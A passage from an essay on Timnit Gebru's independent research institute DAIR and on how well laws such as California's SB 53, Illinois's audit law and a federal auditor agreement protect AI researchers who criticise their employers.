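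The main thing researchers lose by moving outside a company is access. TIME reported that Gebru began work on the disputed language model paper after colleagues at Google asked her about the ethics of such models. An outside institute does not get those questions. Gebru told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that meaningful ethics work should begin while products are still ideas. By that standard DAIR starts too late, because it usually learns of a commercial product when everyone else does.

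It can still test what companies release. Gebru's earlier study *Gender Shades*, with Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab, found that facial analysis systems from IBM and Microsoft worked almost perfectly on white people but much less well on darker-skinned people, especially Black women. According to TIME, the study forced both companies to update their data. It required only the products and a good set of photographs. Gebru was a researcher at Microsoft at the time, which is evidence that a company will sometimes let its own staff criticise it.

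In a 2026 interview with Satyanarayana, Gebru said small organisations can do a lot with little computing power. Her example was Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, which builds tools for language revitalisation and assembled its own small computing cluster instead of renting from Google or Amazon. DAIR has tried to adopt some of Te Hiku's practices. Gebru also said the most important change in American science would be to separate its incentives from corporations and the military, and that funding had to come from elsewhere.

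The example is convincing for groups that want to build something of their own. It is less helpful to anyone who wants to know how a company trained its largest model, because even a cheap cluster doesn't give them access to data or test results that the company keeps private. Getting those requires an employee who is free to speak or an outsider with a legal right to inspect them.

### What the law protects

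Gebru based her case for labour and whistleblower protection on her experience at Google. She told MIT Technology Review that before the final dispute, public relations and policy staff had objected to wording in her team's papers and watered down the results. When Google ordered her to withdraw the language model paper, she wrote a six-page reply to whatever criticisms she could gather. A vice-president responded by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the authors' names. Stronger rights against dismissal might have made it easier for her to refuse, but they would not have given her a right to publish as a Google employee.

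She also spoke about unions as a form of protection. Mitchell belonged to the Alphabet Workers Union, which formed in January 2021, but Google dismissed her the next month. Gebru later argued that technology companies should have to show that their products are safe, as makers of food, cars and medicine do, rather than leaving the public to prove harm. This would reduce the burden on whistleblowers, because the evidence would no longer depend on one employee's willingness to disclose it.

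California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some AI employees the kind of protection Gebru had in mind. It bars companies that develop the most powerful models from punishing certain staff for reporting certain dangers, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. A researcher in a dispute over a paper on bias would struggle to qualify for its protection.

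| Condition for protection under SB 53 | A researcher with a critical paper on bias |
|---|---|
| The employee's job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Probably fails, unless the job also includes such work |
| The employee reasonably believes that the information reveals a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the act | Fails in an ordinary case, since bias is neither |
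| The report goes to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate | An internal complaint could qualify; a conference paper would not |

The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The disputed paper's concerns included biased language and high energy use. Both can do great harm without causing such an incident, so SB 53 would not have protected the paper even if it had been in force in 2020. It suits people like the members of OpenAI's former superalignment team much better.

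California already forbids employers to retaliate against staff who oppose workplace discrimination. That covers part of Gebru's complaint, because she had objected to how Google treated women and Black employees. But a company can still tell its staff not to publish a paper.

Illinois has taken a different approach with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits come closer to Gebru's demand for outside oversight because they do not depend on employees risking their careers. The audit requirement starts in 2028, so there is no record yet of what auditors find or whether companies act on it.

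A federal arrangement will take effect sooner. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement carries out commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as voluntary in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Meta and OpenAI have had internal teams for responsible AI or safety before and dissolved them, so forming a team is the easier part of the agreement. The auditors are new, but the companies will hire them, which creates a conflict of interest. DAIR would have faced the same conflict if it had pursued its early idea of selling audits.

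To review a dispute like Google's, an auditor would need a record of which papers managers had stopped or altered, and why. The minimum standards for internal controls could require companies to keep this record. The standards are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.
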